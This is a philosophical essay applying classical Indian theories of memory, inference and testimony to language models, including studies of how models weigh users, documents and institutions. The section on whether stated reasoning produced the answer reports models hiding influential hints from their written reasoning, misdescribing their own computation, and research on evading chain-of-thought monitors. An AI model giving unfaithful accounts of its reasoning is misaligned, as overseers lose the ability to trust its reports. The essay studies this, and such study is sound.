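Knowledge from a model's weights also fits Vātsyāyana's definition of rumour, since nobody can identify the original speaker any more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nyāya school presumed even rumour to be true until there was reason to doubt it. By that standard, a model may rely on what its weights supply until there is reason to doubt it.

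A person who doubts a remembered fact can often recall who told him and ask whether she was in a position to know. A model asked where it got its count of 146 moons for Saturn may well name NASA, but it generates that name from the same weights as the number, and NASA may only be the most likely source for a number of that kind. Pandey reports in *Lecture on Jainism* that the Buddhists also criticized memory for mixing up similar experiences. A model could similarly mix up the numbers for Saturn's moons, because texts from different years give different counts in nearly identical sentences.

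This account has a gap, because a recollection requires an earlier cognition and it is doubtful that training contains any. Someone who learns from a book understands a statement and accepts it. During training, a program predicts the next piece of text, and the training process adjusts its weights in the same way whether the text is an encyclopedia, a novel or a lie.

A more serious objection is that models generalise beyond what they have read. A model may correctly answer, without a calculator, that 738,214 plus 95,377 is 833,591, although probably no one had ever written that sum down. It can also translate a sentence that its user made up a minute ago. For Udayana, a recollection cannot add even the word "was" to the original, so these answers cannot be recollections, because they have no original.

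The objection refutes the claim that all parametric knowledge is remembered testimony, but not the narrower claim that knowledge of particular facts is. In the Indian theory, too, traces support recollection, but they also supply the concepts people use in perception and the general rules they use in inference. Das distinguishes acquiring information from retrieving information one already has. The same weights can support retrieval when a model answers a question about Saturn and something closer to inference when it calculates a new sum.

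Many answers fall between memory and inference. A model asked how many households a small village has may give a number typical of such villages. The answer looks like a remembered fact, but it is a weak inference from other villages. Nobody testified to the number, so a user who tries to trace it to a speaker will not find one.

### Smoke and fire

In the stock example of inference, a man sees smoke on a mountain and concludes that there is fire there. Smoke is the sign (hetu), fire is what the sign proves (sādhya), and the mountain is the subject of the inference (pakṣa). Dignāga set three tests for a good sign:

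1. The person knows that the sign is present in the subject. There is smoke on this mountain.
2. The person knows of at least one case in which the sign occurs together with what it proves, such as a kitchen hearth.
3. The person knows of no case in which the sign occurs without it.

Taken literally, the second and third tests are easy to pass. A child who has only ever seen smoke in one kitchen passes both. Uddyotakara replaced them with a single, stronger requirement, knowledge of pervasion, which here means knowing that wherever there is smoke, there is fire. If H stands for smoke and S for fire, the pervasion is ∀x(Hx → Sx).

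Pervasion is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) reports that Gaṅgeśa rejected twenty-four definitions before settling on his own. One difficulty affects any definition on which a sign must never occur where the thing it proves is absent. A monkey sitting in a tree touches the branches but not the roots, so the same tree both has and lacks contact with a monkey. Gaṅgeśa's definition therefore excludes only properties that are *completely* absent from some place where the sign is found.

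Uddyotakara also added a step, which he called reflection (parāmarśa), in which the person grasps in a single thought that this mountain has smoke, which fire always accompanies. Someone can know that all smoke comes with fire, and see smoke on the mountain, without connecting the two. Similarly, an agent might have in its context a page that gives Saturn 274 moons in February 2026 and an article about 11 more announced in March, and still answer 274 because it has not combined the two facts.

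Bimal Krishna Matilal, who also wrote the essay on memory, condensed the theory into one line:

K(SpHa) → K(Sa)

Here *a* is the mountain, and SpH means "H as pervaded by S", or smoke of the sort that always comes with fire. K means that the person knows what follows. The arrow means that knowing the mountain has smoke, understood in this way, causes the person to know that it has fire. In a Western logic textbook, an arrow usually means only that the second statement is true if the first is.

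The K on the left also matters. "All smoke comes from dragons, and there is smoke on the mountain, so there is a dragon on the mountain" is a valid argument in Western logic. Indian authors would class it as a fallacy, because nobody can gain knowledge from a premise that is not known. It follows that if someone discovers an exception to his rule, his earlier reasoning from it was only ever a semblance of inference.

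### Hidden conditions

Indian logicians hold that one can infer fire from smoke but not smoke from fire, because fire smokes only when its fuel is wet. In their example, a red-hot iron ball has fire in it but gives off no smoke. The wet fuel is an upādhi, an additional condition that the person inferring smoke from fire has overlooked.

Gaṅgeśa's predecessors defined such a condition by how it relates to the sign H and to the thing S that H is supposed to prove. Everything that has S also has the condition U, but something has H without having U:

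- ∀x(Sx → Ux): wherever there is smoke, there is wet fuel.
- ∃x(Hx & ¬Ux): somewhere there is fire without wet fuel.

The iron ball has fire but no wet fuel. If it smoked, it would have wet fuel, by the first line. So it does not smoke, and the supposed pervasion fails because at least one fire occurs without smoke. Adding wet fuel to the reason repairs the inference, because fire *and* wet fuel together do prove smoke. *History of Indian Philosophy* explains that the original inference, from smoke to fire, is safe because the absence of wet wood can result in fire without smoke but not smoke without fire.

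In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody has seen Al lose his temper many times and expects another outburst in the same circumstances. He has not noticed that Al only loses his temper with Belle, who is away today.

A charge of this kind itself relies on a pervasion, which the other side can dispute. Nyāya argued that the earth must have a maker because it is an effect, like a pot. The Buddhists answered that the inference has a hidden condition, since every maker has a visible body and growing grass is an effect with no such maker. Gaṅgeśa denied that every maker has a body. The Buddhist objection depends on a general claim about makers, which is no easier to establish than the Nyāya claim about effects.

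An image model could make almost the same mistake about fire. Suppose it is trained to report smoke using thousands of photographs of campfires, all burning damp wood. Flames appear with smoke in every picture, so the model may come to report smoke whenever it detects flames. It would then wrongly report smoke from a gas hob. Engineers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. The model might score perfectly on another thousand pictures of such campfires, so that test would not reveal the fault. The test has to include flames without damp fuel, the case covered by the second line of the definition.

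The parallel is inexact in two ways. A hidden condition is by definition present in every case of the thing to be proved, while the correlations that mislead models are usually a matter of degree. Also, for Gaṅgeśa, a person who becomes aware of the condition can no longer draw the conclusion, whereas a model might be able to explain that gas flames give off no visible smoke and still misread the photographs until somebody retrains it.

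### The Cārvāka objection

If hidden conditions can escape notice, it is unclear how anyone could know that none remain, which strengthens the Cārvāka objection that nobody has observed every case a rule covers. Gaṅgeśa knew that people had seen iron scratch things made of earth hundreds of times before finding that it cannot scratch diamond, which was also classed as earth. He admitted that repeated observation does not in general rule out an exception.

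*Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* also sets out the second half of the objection. If someone does know that all cases of smoke are cases of fire, he would seem to know already that the smoke on this mountain is a case of fire, so the inference teaches him nothing. Shah records in *Indian Logic Part 02* that Jayanta used a similar argument against the Buddhists, saying that all inference would be futile if people had to observe every relevant case first.

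Dharmakīrti answered that a sound inference requires more than having seen two things together. In one kind of inference, the sign by its nature could not exist without the thing it proves, as when being a śiṃśapā oak proves that something is a tree. In another, the thing proved is the cause of the sign, as fire is of smoke. (His third kind, from non-perception to absence, covers the missing elephant.) Someone who knows that fire produces smoke does not have to inspect every fire. The Buddhists described a five-step test for this causal relation, in which one observes neither fire nor smoke, then fire, then smoke, then the fire gone, then the smoke gone. This is much better evidence than many sightings of smoke with fire, but it tests only one fire, and the Cārvāka can still ask how anyone knows that the next one will behave the same way.

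Nyāya authors recommended looking for cases where both things are present, cases where both are absent, and exceptions, and ruling out hidden conditions. If doubt remained, they added suppositional reasoning (tarka), which shows that the doubt leads to something absurd. Some later members of the school also held that a person who sees one instance of smoke perceives the universal "smoke-ness", and through it all smoke in a general way. This helps with the second half of the objection, because knowing about smoke in general does not tell anyone that there is smoke on this particular mountain, so a person can still learn something by looking.

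Gaṅgeśa's main reply appealed to the doubter's own actions. The doubter lights a fire when he wants smoke, perhaps to drive off mosquitoes, eats when he is hungry, and speaks when he wants to tell somebody something. Gaṅgeśa quotes Udayana's rule that people can doubt only up to the point where their doubt contradicts their own actions.

This shows that the sceptic does not live by his doubt, but not that the rule is true. Gaṅgeśa did not think that knowledge requires freedom from every possible doubt. His reply is most persuasive for rules that people keep testing in daily life. Anyone who lights a fire to keep mosquitoes away finds out the same evening if he was wrong. A model that applies a pattern from its training data to an unfamiliar kind of case may get no such correction, and acting on the pattern very regularly is no evidence that the pattern holds.

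### Fallacious reasons

The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists five kinds of fallacious reason (hetvābhāsa, "semblance of a reason").

| Kind | Fault | Classical example | Example from an agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviating | The sign also occurs without the thing it should prove | There is smoke here, because there is fire | The code is correct, because it ran without an error |
| Contradictory | The sign proves the opposite | Sound is eternal, because it is produced | Nothing uses this file, because three programs load it |
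| Counterbalanced | An equally good reason supports the opposite conclusion | Sound is eternal, because it cannot be touched, like space; it is not eternal, because it is produced, like a pot | The meeting is on Monday, because the calendar gives Monday; it is on Tuesday, because an equally recent invitation gives Tuesday |
| Unestablished | The sign is not there | The lake is on fire, because it is smoky | The change is safe, because the tests cover it, when there are no tests |
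| Defeated | People already know that the conclusion is false | Fire is cold, because it is a substance | Twelve plus seven is 40, because the program printed 40 |

Deviation has two more unusual forms. In the first, the sign is found only in the subject, as when someone argues that sound is eternal because it is sound, so no other case could confirm or refute the link. In the second, the subject is everything that exists, as in an argument that everything is momentary, so nothing outside the dispute can serve as evidence.

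Several of these would not count as logical errors in a Western textbook. The argument about the lake has no flaw in its form, and one has to look at the lake to find the fault. The counterbalanced reason may have no defect of its own, but it stops giving knowledge when an opponent produces an equally strong rival argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that knowledge has a social side for Gaṅgeśa, who separates faults of the reason from faults of the person, such as inattention.

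### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

For Uddyotakara, reflection is the event that triggers the conclusion. Suppose a man believes that the mountain is on fire because his neighbour told him, and then points to the smoke to seem observant. He cites a good reason, but he learned about the fire from testimony. Similarly, when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the written argument may not be what produced the answer.

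Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the rest, the models' arguments left out the hint, even though it had changed their answer. In Nyāya terms, the hint worked as testimony and the argument was at least partly a semblance of inference. The argument may still have contributed to the answer, since the reasoning could have narrowed the choice to two options before the hint decided between them.

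A model can also reach an answer by a sound process and then describe that process wrongly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the columns and carrying the one.

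This would have puzzled Gaṅgeśa, who held that people are directly aware of their own cognitions. This awareness, called apperception, cannot be wrong about what a cognition is about, and it is presumably right about whether the cognition was a perception, an inference or something else. Haiku's account of how it adds does not warrant the same presumption. The account more likely comes from the many explanations of column addition in its training text, which would make it another case of remembered testimony.

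A model's written reasoning sometimes visibly disagrees with its answer. In the 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen models often wrote down the correct value of a sum and then answered with the false number from the tool. The calculation they had written out did not produce those answers.

Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. When the researchers made tasks hard enough that the models needed the intermediate steps, those steps revealed much more of what the models were doing. How hard a task has to be depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which changes from one generation of models to the next.

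A researcher can test whether a step in the model's written reasoning helps cause its answer by altering the step, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the step was helping to cause the answer, as Uddyotakara's theory requires. If the answer stays the same, the step may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the error without mentioning it, so the researcher also has to read what the model wrote next.

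## Testimony and when a speaker's word is enough

A man who hears from his neighbour that the mountain is on fire could give the neighbour's word as his reason for believing it, instead of pointing to smoke. Indian philosophers disagreed about whether the neighbour's word is enough. Nyāya holds that it gives the man knowledge directly if the neighbour is trustworthy. The Buddhists and Vaiśeṣika hold that he has to infer the fire from the neighbour's reliability. Mīmāṃsā holds that he learns of the fire from the words themselves, unless something is wrong with the speaker.

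### The trustworthy speaker

The *Nyāya-sūtra* (1.1.7) defines testimony as what a trustworthy person (āpta) communicates. Vātsyāyana explains that such a person has direct knowledge of something and speaks from a desire to communicate it as he knows it. Munsi (2017), in *Śrīharṣa Miśra’s critique of Trustworthiness*, lists four conditions that scholars have drawn from this passage and from Vācaspati Miśra's commentary on it:

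1. The speaker has first-hand knowledge of the matter. This excludes ignorance and error.
2. He wants to pass on what he knows without distortion. This excludes selfishness, lack of compassion and a wish to mislead.
3. The desire moves him to speak. This excludes laziness.
4. He can express himself properly. This excludes carelessness and defects of the speech organs.

Taken literally, the first condition would rule out learning history from a historian. Vācaspati therefore took "direct knowledge" to cover anything the speaker has rightly established through any source. Jayanta agreed that speakers who have only inferred something can still be trustworthy about it.

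Vātsyāyana adds that the definition applies equally to seers, nobles and *mlecchas*, foreigners who did not follow Vedic practices. Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya translate the word as "barbarian". Other societies have been more selective. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, cites the historian Steven Shapin's finding that seventeenth-century English science relied on the word of gentlemen, because merchants and labourers were under economic pressures that might tempt them to lie. Vātsyāyana's version is better because a speaker's rank, though it may be evidence of knowledge or honesty, is not a substitute for either.

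Much less is required of the hearer than of the speaker. According to *Our epistemic dependence on others* (Picascia 2023), he must know the language, and the sentence must be grammatical, meaningful and clearly coherent. He does not have to know that the speaker is trustworthy. As long as he has no evidence to the contrary, he gains knowledge by hearing the sentence. Whether the man knows about the fire therefore depends on facts about his neighbour that he may never have checked.

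### Testimony as an inference

Opponents of this view say that the man reasons his way to the fire, even if he does it too quickly to notice. Freschi (2017), in *There is only “Philosophy”*, sets out a chain of steps that such an inference could follow. Applied to the neighbour, it runs:

1. The neighbour says that the mountain is on fire.
2. If he says so, he wants to express that the mountain is on fire.
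3. If he wants to express this, it is so, because he is a reliable speaker.
4. Therefore, the mountain is on fire.

The second step goes from words to a thought, and the third from a thought to the world.

Critics objected that testimony does not have the structure of an inference. Smoke rises from the same mountain that is burning, but a word need not be near the thing it refers to. People in India talk about Laṅkā, which is elsewhere, and about King Yudhiṣṭhira, who died long ago. The tenth-century commentator Śrīdhara replied for Vaiśeṣika that the subject of the inference is the speaker (Jha 1915, *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*). When a man says the word for "cow", a listener infers that he intends to speak of an animal with a hump, because the listener says that word when he has the same intention. Śrīdhara compared words to a traders' gesture in which a raised forefinger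 meant ten. An observer infers the number from what the trader intends, and the gesture works only because traders have agreed on it.

The third step is harder to defend. According to Picascia, Dignāga thought a hearer could establish it from the speaker's record. On this view, if people have proved reliable about things we can check, their statements about things we cannot check, such as heaven, are equally reliable.

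Dharmakīrti argued that a speaker's apparent honesty and past accuracy don't establish that a statement is true. Honesty depends on mental qualities that nobody can observe, and people can fake the behaviour that suggests them. Someone who was right before may also be wrong now. Unless the hearer can confirm the statement in some other way, he can infer from it only what the speaker wants to express.

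Munsi gives an example of how a good record can mislead. Someone who knows 3,000 German words tests someone who knows 300, happens to ask only about words the other person knows, and concludes that the other person knows German well. A developer could make the same mistake by testing an AI model on a narrow set of questions. Still, Dharmakīrti's argument counts mainly against certainty. A long record on similar questions can make a statement probable, although it is not the exceptionless link that Indian logicians wanted from an inference.

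### Checking a report and learning from it

Uddyotakara held that the definition of testimony requires the speaker to be trustworthy, but doesn't require the hearer to know this or to know that the statement is true. He was answering an opponent who argued that testimony is never a separate source. According to the opponent, if the hearer must know that the speaker is trustworthy, he learns by inference, and if he must know that the statement is true, he learns by perception, because he has to go and look.

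Jayanta developed this into a distinction between learning from a report and checking it. Verifying a speaker's credibility confirms that the hearer's belief was knowledge before the check. If the man finds out the next day that his neighbour had just come down from the mountain, he discovers that he already knew about the fire.

Jayanta also thought that demanding confirmation every time would be harmful. A patient who refuses medicine until she has her own evidence that it works will stay ill longer. A student who doubts a book's opening account of its subject will never read far enough to find out whether the account was right. Neither has a particular reason to doubt, only the thought that the doctor or author might be wrong. But a patient who has evidence that the doctor is a fraud should wait.

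The Buddhists could accept all this as advice about how to act. Dharmakīrti denied that scripture is a source of knowledge, but he thought it rational to follow a scripture one has examined critically, since there is no other way to pursue religious goals. Likewise, the patient can take the medicine without knowing it works. Picascia thinks Nyāya better explains why acting on reports usually succeeds, because both sides hold that successful action requires knowledge. The Buddhists could avoid this conclusion by giving up that principle, since a patient who takes the medicine on a correct belief that falls short of knowledge would still be cured.

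The distinction between learning and checking is sound, and it explains how an AI could gain knowledge from a page whose author it has never investigated. But it does not help much with choosing what to believe. When two pages conflict, the AI needs evidence about their authors to decide which one to trust. How much evidence it needs depends partly on whether a cognition counts as valid by default.

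### Liars and parrots

A speaker can fail the Nyāya conditions and still say something true. Suppose a user who thinks Saturn has 285 moons tries to mislead a chatbot by telling it 293, which happens to be the correct number.

Freschi calls this the problem of the misled liar. Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century Advaita philosopher, attacked Nyāya with a similar case, which Munsi describes. A man means to say "there is no jar" but accidentally says "there is a jar", and there is one. The hearer's cognition is true, nothing contradicts it, and he will find the jar if he goes to fetch it. Śrīharṣa argued that the sentence is a source of knowledge even though the speaker is defective. Nyāya can answer that the hearer was lucky, like someone who mistakes mist for smoke on a hill that happens to be burning. This answer is more convincing, because if the man had said what he intended, the hearer would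 have believed something false.

Śrīharṣa also objected to every definition of a trustworthy person he considered. If a trustworthy person is someone who describes things as he saw them, the definition includes a man who mistakes a shell for silver. If he is someone who never says anything false, it excludes even Yudhiṣṭhira, who was famous for his honesty but once misled an enemy about whether a man or an elephant of the same name had died. Nyāya could say that a person is trustworthy *in a particular matter* if he describes it as he knows it to be. Śrīharṣa complained that this would apply to only one speaker and one subject at a time, and so give no general rule. But the rule can be general even if people have to apply it case by case, for example by trusting a doctor about medicine but not about the stock market.

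A different problem for the sincerity condition comes from an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, which Freschi cites. A biology teacher believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, although she does not believe in it. Lackey concludes that theories of testimony should focus on what speakers say, not on what they believe. Nyāya could reply that the teacher is passing on the testimony of biologists, who do believe it.

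Later Nyāya authors discussed a parrot that utters a true sentence. The parrot knows nothing about the subject and does not intend to tell anyone anything, yet people who hear it understand the sentence. Some of these authors attributed the intention behind the sentence to God if it was true and to the parrot's trainer if it was false. This looks contrived, and it would be simpler to attribute the intention to the trainer in both cases, since he taught the parrot the sentence in both. If he taught it to say "the well is dry" because he knew that the well was dry, people who hear the parrot learn this from him.

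### Texts without an author

Mīmāṃsā used its theory of language to defend the Vedas, which it regards as eternal. The argument has four steps:

1. Words convey their meaning by their own power, and what they convey is valid unless something overturns it.
2. When testimony is false, the fault lies with a speaker who was ignorant, deceitful or careless.
3. The Vedas have no author.
4. Therefore, no author's fault can have made them false.

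Mīmāṃsā holds that religious duty, the main subject of the Vedas, cannot be known through perception or inference, so neither these nor any human source could overturn the Vedas.

Mīmāṃsā authors were more suspicious of human speakers. Freschi explains that in the Prābhākara branch, doubts about a speaker suspend the natural power of the words until the hearer has inferred that the speaker is reliable. By then the hearer has also inferred the fact, so the words only repeat it. For everyday speech, this is very close to the Buddhist and Vaiśeṣika position.

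Śrīdhara attacked the first and third steps. He argued that if words had a natural connection to their meanings, *cora* could not mean "thief" in northern India and "cooked rice" in the south. He also argued that the sentences of the Vedas must come from an intelligent being, as other sentences do. That nobody remembers an author does not show there was none, he said, because nobody remembers who dug an old well either.

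Jayanta argued that the Vedas are valid because God composed them. According to Shah, he thought God literally meets the conditions for a trustworthy speaker, because God perceives religious duty, is compassionate enough to want to tell people about it, and composed the texts.

The step from having no author to being free of error is also weak. A text without an author lacks one source of error, but it also lacks whatever might have connected its words to the facts. A sentence made of randomly drawn words has no deceitful author, but that is no reason to believe it. The whole argument therefore depends on its first step, the claim that what words convey is valid by default.

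The Mīmāṃsā defence of authorless texts does not apply to a language model's output. The output may seem authorless, since nobody composed the particular sentences, but it can repeat the mistakes of the human authors in the model's training text.

### Hume and Reid

European philosophers usually trace the same disagreement to two eighteenth-century Scots. David Hume held that people are entitled to rely on testimony because they have repeatedly found that reports match the facts. Thomas Reid held in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people don't need this evidence to be entitled to rely on testimony. He thought God gave them an inclination to tell the truth and another to believe what they hear, and that the two work together.

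Hume is close to Dignāga, since both base trust in testimony on an observed record. But Freschi points out that Hume, as philosophers usually interpret him, justifies trust in testimony as a whole, while the Indian authors justify trust in one report at a time. She also notes a dissenting view that Hume was less sweeping about everyday conversation. Dignāga is closer to the contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who wants hearers to keep assessing each speaker for signs of trustworthiness. Dharmakīrti would reject both Western accounts, because he thought that a good record does not carry over to the next statement and that speakers can fake signs of trustworthiness.

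Like Nyāya, Reid does not require the hearer to construct an argument, but he appeals to human nature in general, while Nyāya appeals to the particular speaker. When a skilled liar deceives someone, Reid's two inclinations, to tell the truth and to believe what others say, explain why the victim believes him. For Nyāya, the victim has received only a semblance of testimony. Mīmāṃsā also starts from trust, but places it in language rather than in speakers. It differs most from Reid on authorless texts, which it considers the safest kind. Reid's inclination to tell the truth gives such texts no support because they have no speaker.

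Neither Western argument transfers easily to an AI. Hume's argument requires someone to check reports against facts, but a language model has learned nearly everything from reports. Reid's argument depends on the natural honesty he attributes to people, so it gives no reason to believe text that a program produced.

### A web page, an anonymous post and a user's claim

Suppose an AI reads a NASA page that puts the number of Saturn's moons at 274 and an anonymous forum post that puts it at 293. Its user insists the number is 285. The table shows what each position on testimony requires the AI to know about a speaker before it believes the speaker's number.

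| Position | NASA's page | Anonymous post | User's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyāya | Nothing, unless there is reason to doubt that NASA knows or is honest | Nothing, unless there is reason for doubt, which is hard to settle without a name | Nothing, unless there is reason for doubt, such as a conflicting source |
| Vaiśeṣika and Dignāga | That NASA has a good record on such counts | That the poster has a good record, which nobody can look up | That this user has been right about similar things |
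| Dharmakīrti | No record is enough; the count itself needs confirming | The same | The same |
| Mīmāṃsā, if it trusts human words by default | Nothing, unless a fault in NASA comes to light | Nothing, unless a fault in the poster comes to light | Nothing, unless a fault in the user comes to light |

The conflict between the three numbers gives the AI a reason for doubt, so it needs evidence even on the trusting positions. Most people would start with NASA, which has by far the best record. It also meets all four conditions on a speaker, but its number is out of date. None of the conditions covers time, so anyone who uses them as a checklist should add the date.

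The anonymous post is correct, but the AI has little reason to believe it. Freschi (2013), in *Goldberg and the problem of Anonymous Assertions*, discusses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's explanation that people normally vouch for what they assert, but readers know that nobody can hold an anonymous poster responsible. Goldberg allows exceptions for places where somebody vets the posts and for places such as Wikipedia, where readers can easily correct mistakes. Freschi adds that an unsigned editorial can carry more weight than a signed article, because the whole newspaper's reputation is at stake. When the speaker is anonymous, the AI should therefore look for evidence about the site, such as whether it has moderators. Better still, it can check the number against the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's list, which confirms it.

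How much the user's word counts depends on the subject. If a user says that she has a headache or that there are three eggs in her fridge, she knows this first-hand, and a web page is unlikely to have better information. When she says how many moons Saturn has, she is relaying EarthSky, so the AI should ask where she found the number and judge that source. In a new conversation, the AI usually has no track record for the user, so Dignāga's inference lacks its third step. It could use how often users in general are right about such things, as Hume might, but that is weak evidence about her. Whether the AI should do what she asks is a separate question, because knowing about something does not in itself give a speaker authority to command.

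### Whether a machine can be a trustworthy speaker

AI systems increasingly read text written by other AI systems. Freiman finds that most philosophers who write about testimony think only persons can give it. Their reasons are that machines have no intentions, that nobody can hold them responsible as rational agents, and that people can rely on machines but not trust them, since a machine cannot betray anyone. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn train times from them.

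Freiman agrees that machines lack these human characteristics, and therefore proposes a separate category, AI testimony. A person gains knowledge that something is so by AI testimony if:

1. the AI's output states it, or the person can infer it from the output;
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
3. the output comes across to the person much as a human's testimony would;
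4. it is true.

A phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother does not count as testifying, because the testimony is the brother's. Nor does a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions. A chatbot does count, and so does a virtual assistant that looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and composes a sentence about it.

The definition has no condition on reliability, so a chatbot's lucky guess would give a person knowledge. It also applies only to human hearers, and its third condition makes little sense for an AI agent reading another AI's output as plain text. How human the output seems has no bearing on whether it is true, so an account for machine readers could replace the third condition with something like the Nyāya requirement that the speaker have knowledge.

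Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues that machines can testify and uses an argument from deception to show that the intermediate category of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. Billy Wheeler had earlier proposed that a testifier is anything that can deceive or withhold information as the situation requires. This criterion is odd from the Nyāya point of view, because a trustworthy speaker is someone who does not deceive. The ability to deceive is at most a sign that the speaker's honesty would be meaningful.

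A different approach treats machine output as an instrument reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that whether a chatbot serves as a testifier or an instrument depends on how the recipient uses its output. Someone who believes its answer as it stands is treating it as a testifier, while someone who corrects for its known errors is treating it as an instrument. An instrument used this way has to be stable but need not be truthful. A clock that is always ten minutes fast can still be used to tell the time. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often mistranslated technical terms into Japanese, but in patterns that a user could learn and correct.

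Iizuka also calculates how far a careful reader can make up for an unreliable source. Let a be the probability that the AI's statement is true, and b the probability that the reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an accepted statement is true is ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). If the AI is right 60% of the time and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the accepted statements are true. If the reader does no better than chance, the figure stays at 60%. This is a particular danger when one AI judges another's statements, because two models that learned the same mistakes from the same texts will rate each other's errors as plausible.

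Classical authors did not have to consider talking machines. Freschi suspects they would have treated a clock as a sign from which people infer the time, although Matthew Dasti counts clocks as testimony. A clock that speaks the words "It is eight o'clock" is harder to classify. Freschi compares it to a call-centre worker who reads the amount of a phone bill from a screen and does little more than an answering machine could.

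The objection that machines have no intention to inform is serious for Nyāya, whose second condition is a desire to communicate. Freiman replies that people also learn from diaries, such as Sylvia Plath's, which the writer did not intend them to read. This shows that a speaker need not intend to inform a particular reader. But Plath had beliefs and expressed them in her diary, so the example does not show that words can be testimony when their source has no beliefs to express.

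We can trace a parrot's words to its trainer, and a railway announcement to somebody at the railway who chose the words. This works less well for a chatbot. If a chatbot answers that Saturn has 274 moons, no engineer taught it that sentence, and its engineers may not know how many moons Saturn has. Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind a system, which may settle who should answer for a mistake, but not whether any of them knew the fact.

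The inferential account fits machine text best because it does not require an intention. It can skip the step from words to thought and use the system's record on similar questions to support the step from words to world. Dharmakīrti's warning that a good record may not carry over to a new case still applies, especially when a developer replaces the model with a new version. But such records can be much better than those for human speakers. As Iizuka points out, people can ask a chatbot the same question many times in slightly different words and share what they find, which would be rude and impractical with a person.

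An agent that receives another model's summary of a web page should therefore ask how often that model's summaries match their sources, and whether the page's author knows the subject and is honest. If the author is also a model, the agent has to judge it by its record too, which it can do only if it can find out which model wrote the page.

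## How language models weigh users, documents and institutions

Nyāya requires a speaker to be knowledgeable and honest, but a language model usually has little evidence of either. It may have only a label, such as "user", "document" or the name of a newspaper, though sometimes it also has a track record or an account of how the speaker got the information. Five studies from 2026 varied these details and measured how much the models' answers changed.

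### Users against documents

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school arithmetic. Each model answered first on its own, then again after a user, a document or both had asserted an answer, which could be right or wrong. The user's and the document's assertions had the same content, so the only real difference was the source named in the prompt.

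The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a right answer. The factors were whether the language model had been right when it answered alone, whether a user made a correct assertion, and whether a document contained one. Each factor's odds ratio is the number by which it multiplies those odds. If GPT-4o had even odds of answering a common-sense question correctly, a correct assertion from a user would raise them to about 7.9 to 1, and one from a document would raise them to about 10.5 to 1.

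| Model and questions | Right when alone | Correct user | Correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, common sense | 69.95 | 7.88 | 10.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, common sense | 17.44 | 11.37 | 22.46 |
| Llama 3 8B before further training, arithmetic | 8.17 | 59.78 | 49.86 |

Correct documents raised the odds more than correct users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set (72.2%). The preference was mild, with the user's odds ratio averaging about 0.9 times the document's. It grew when developers trained models further, after their initial training on text, to be helpful and follow instructions. In the Llama family, the user-to-document ratio fell from 1.19, which favors users, to 0.85, which favors documents. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

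These odds ratios describe only correct assertions. When a model had answered correctly on its own and a source then asserted a wrong answer, the model kept its own answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average. It resisted wrong answers from users somewhat better than those from documents. When it had answered incorrectly on its own, it accepted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time. Most of the models therefore accepted the source's answer in most cases, whether the source was right or wrong.

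The models here were responding to whether a claim was labelled as coming from a user or a document. The prompts gave no evidence of either source's knowledge or honesty, and both were right equally often. The label mattered less when the assertions sounded natural. When GPT-4o had written the claims to fit the context of each question, users had almost exactly as much influence as documents.

The study's design cannot show whether preferring documents is a mistake. Neither a user nor a document has special access to the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the study includes no questions about things a user knows first-hand. The models are also several generations old. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025.

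Training can make a model better at resisting false assertions but less likely to accept good corrections. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples covering every combination of right and wrong assertions. Afterwards, it kept a correct answer against a false assertion 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted good corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. The training was worthwhile when the user and the document disagreed, because accuracy in those cases rose from 60% to 74%.

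### Governments, newspapers and private people

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a document's source affects which information language models accept. It compared government bodies, newspapers, private people and social media users. The researchers invented all the sources and used facts about fictional people, places and things, so that the 13 models could not rely on what they had learned in training. In one prompt, two tables gave different dates of birth for a woman called Sarah Kim, and the model had to pick one. One table might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a social media user.

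The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources to tables that had none. They showed each pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position alone.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Across the models, governments ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, while age, sex and academic titles made little difference.

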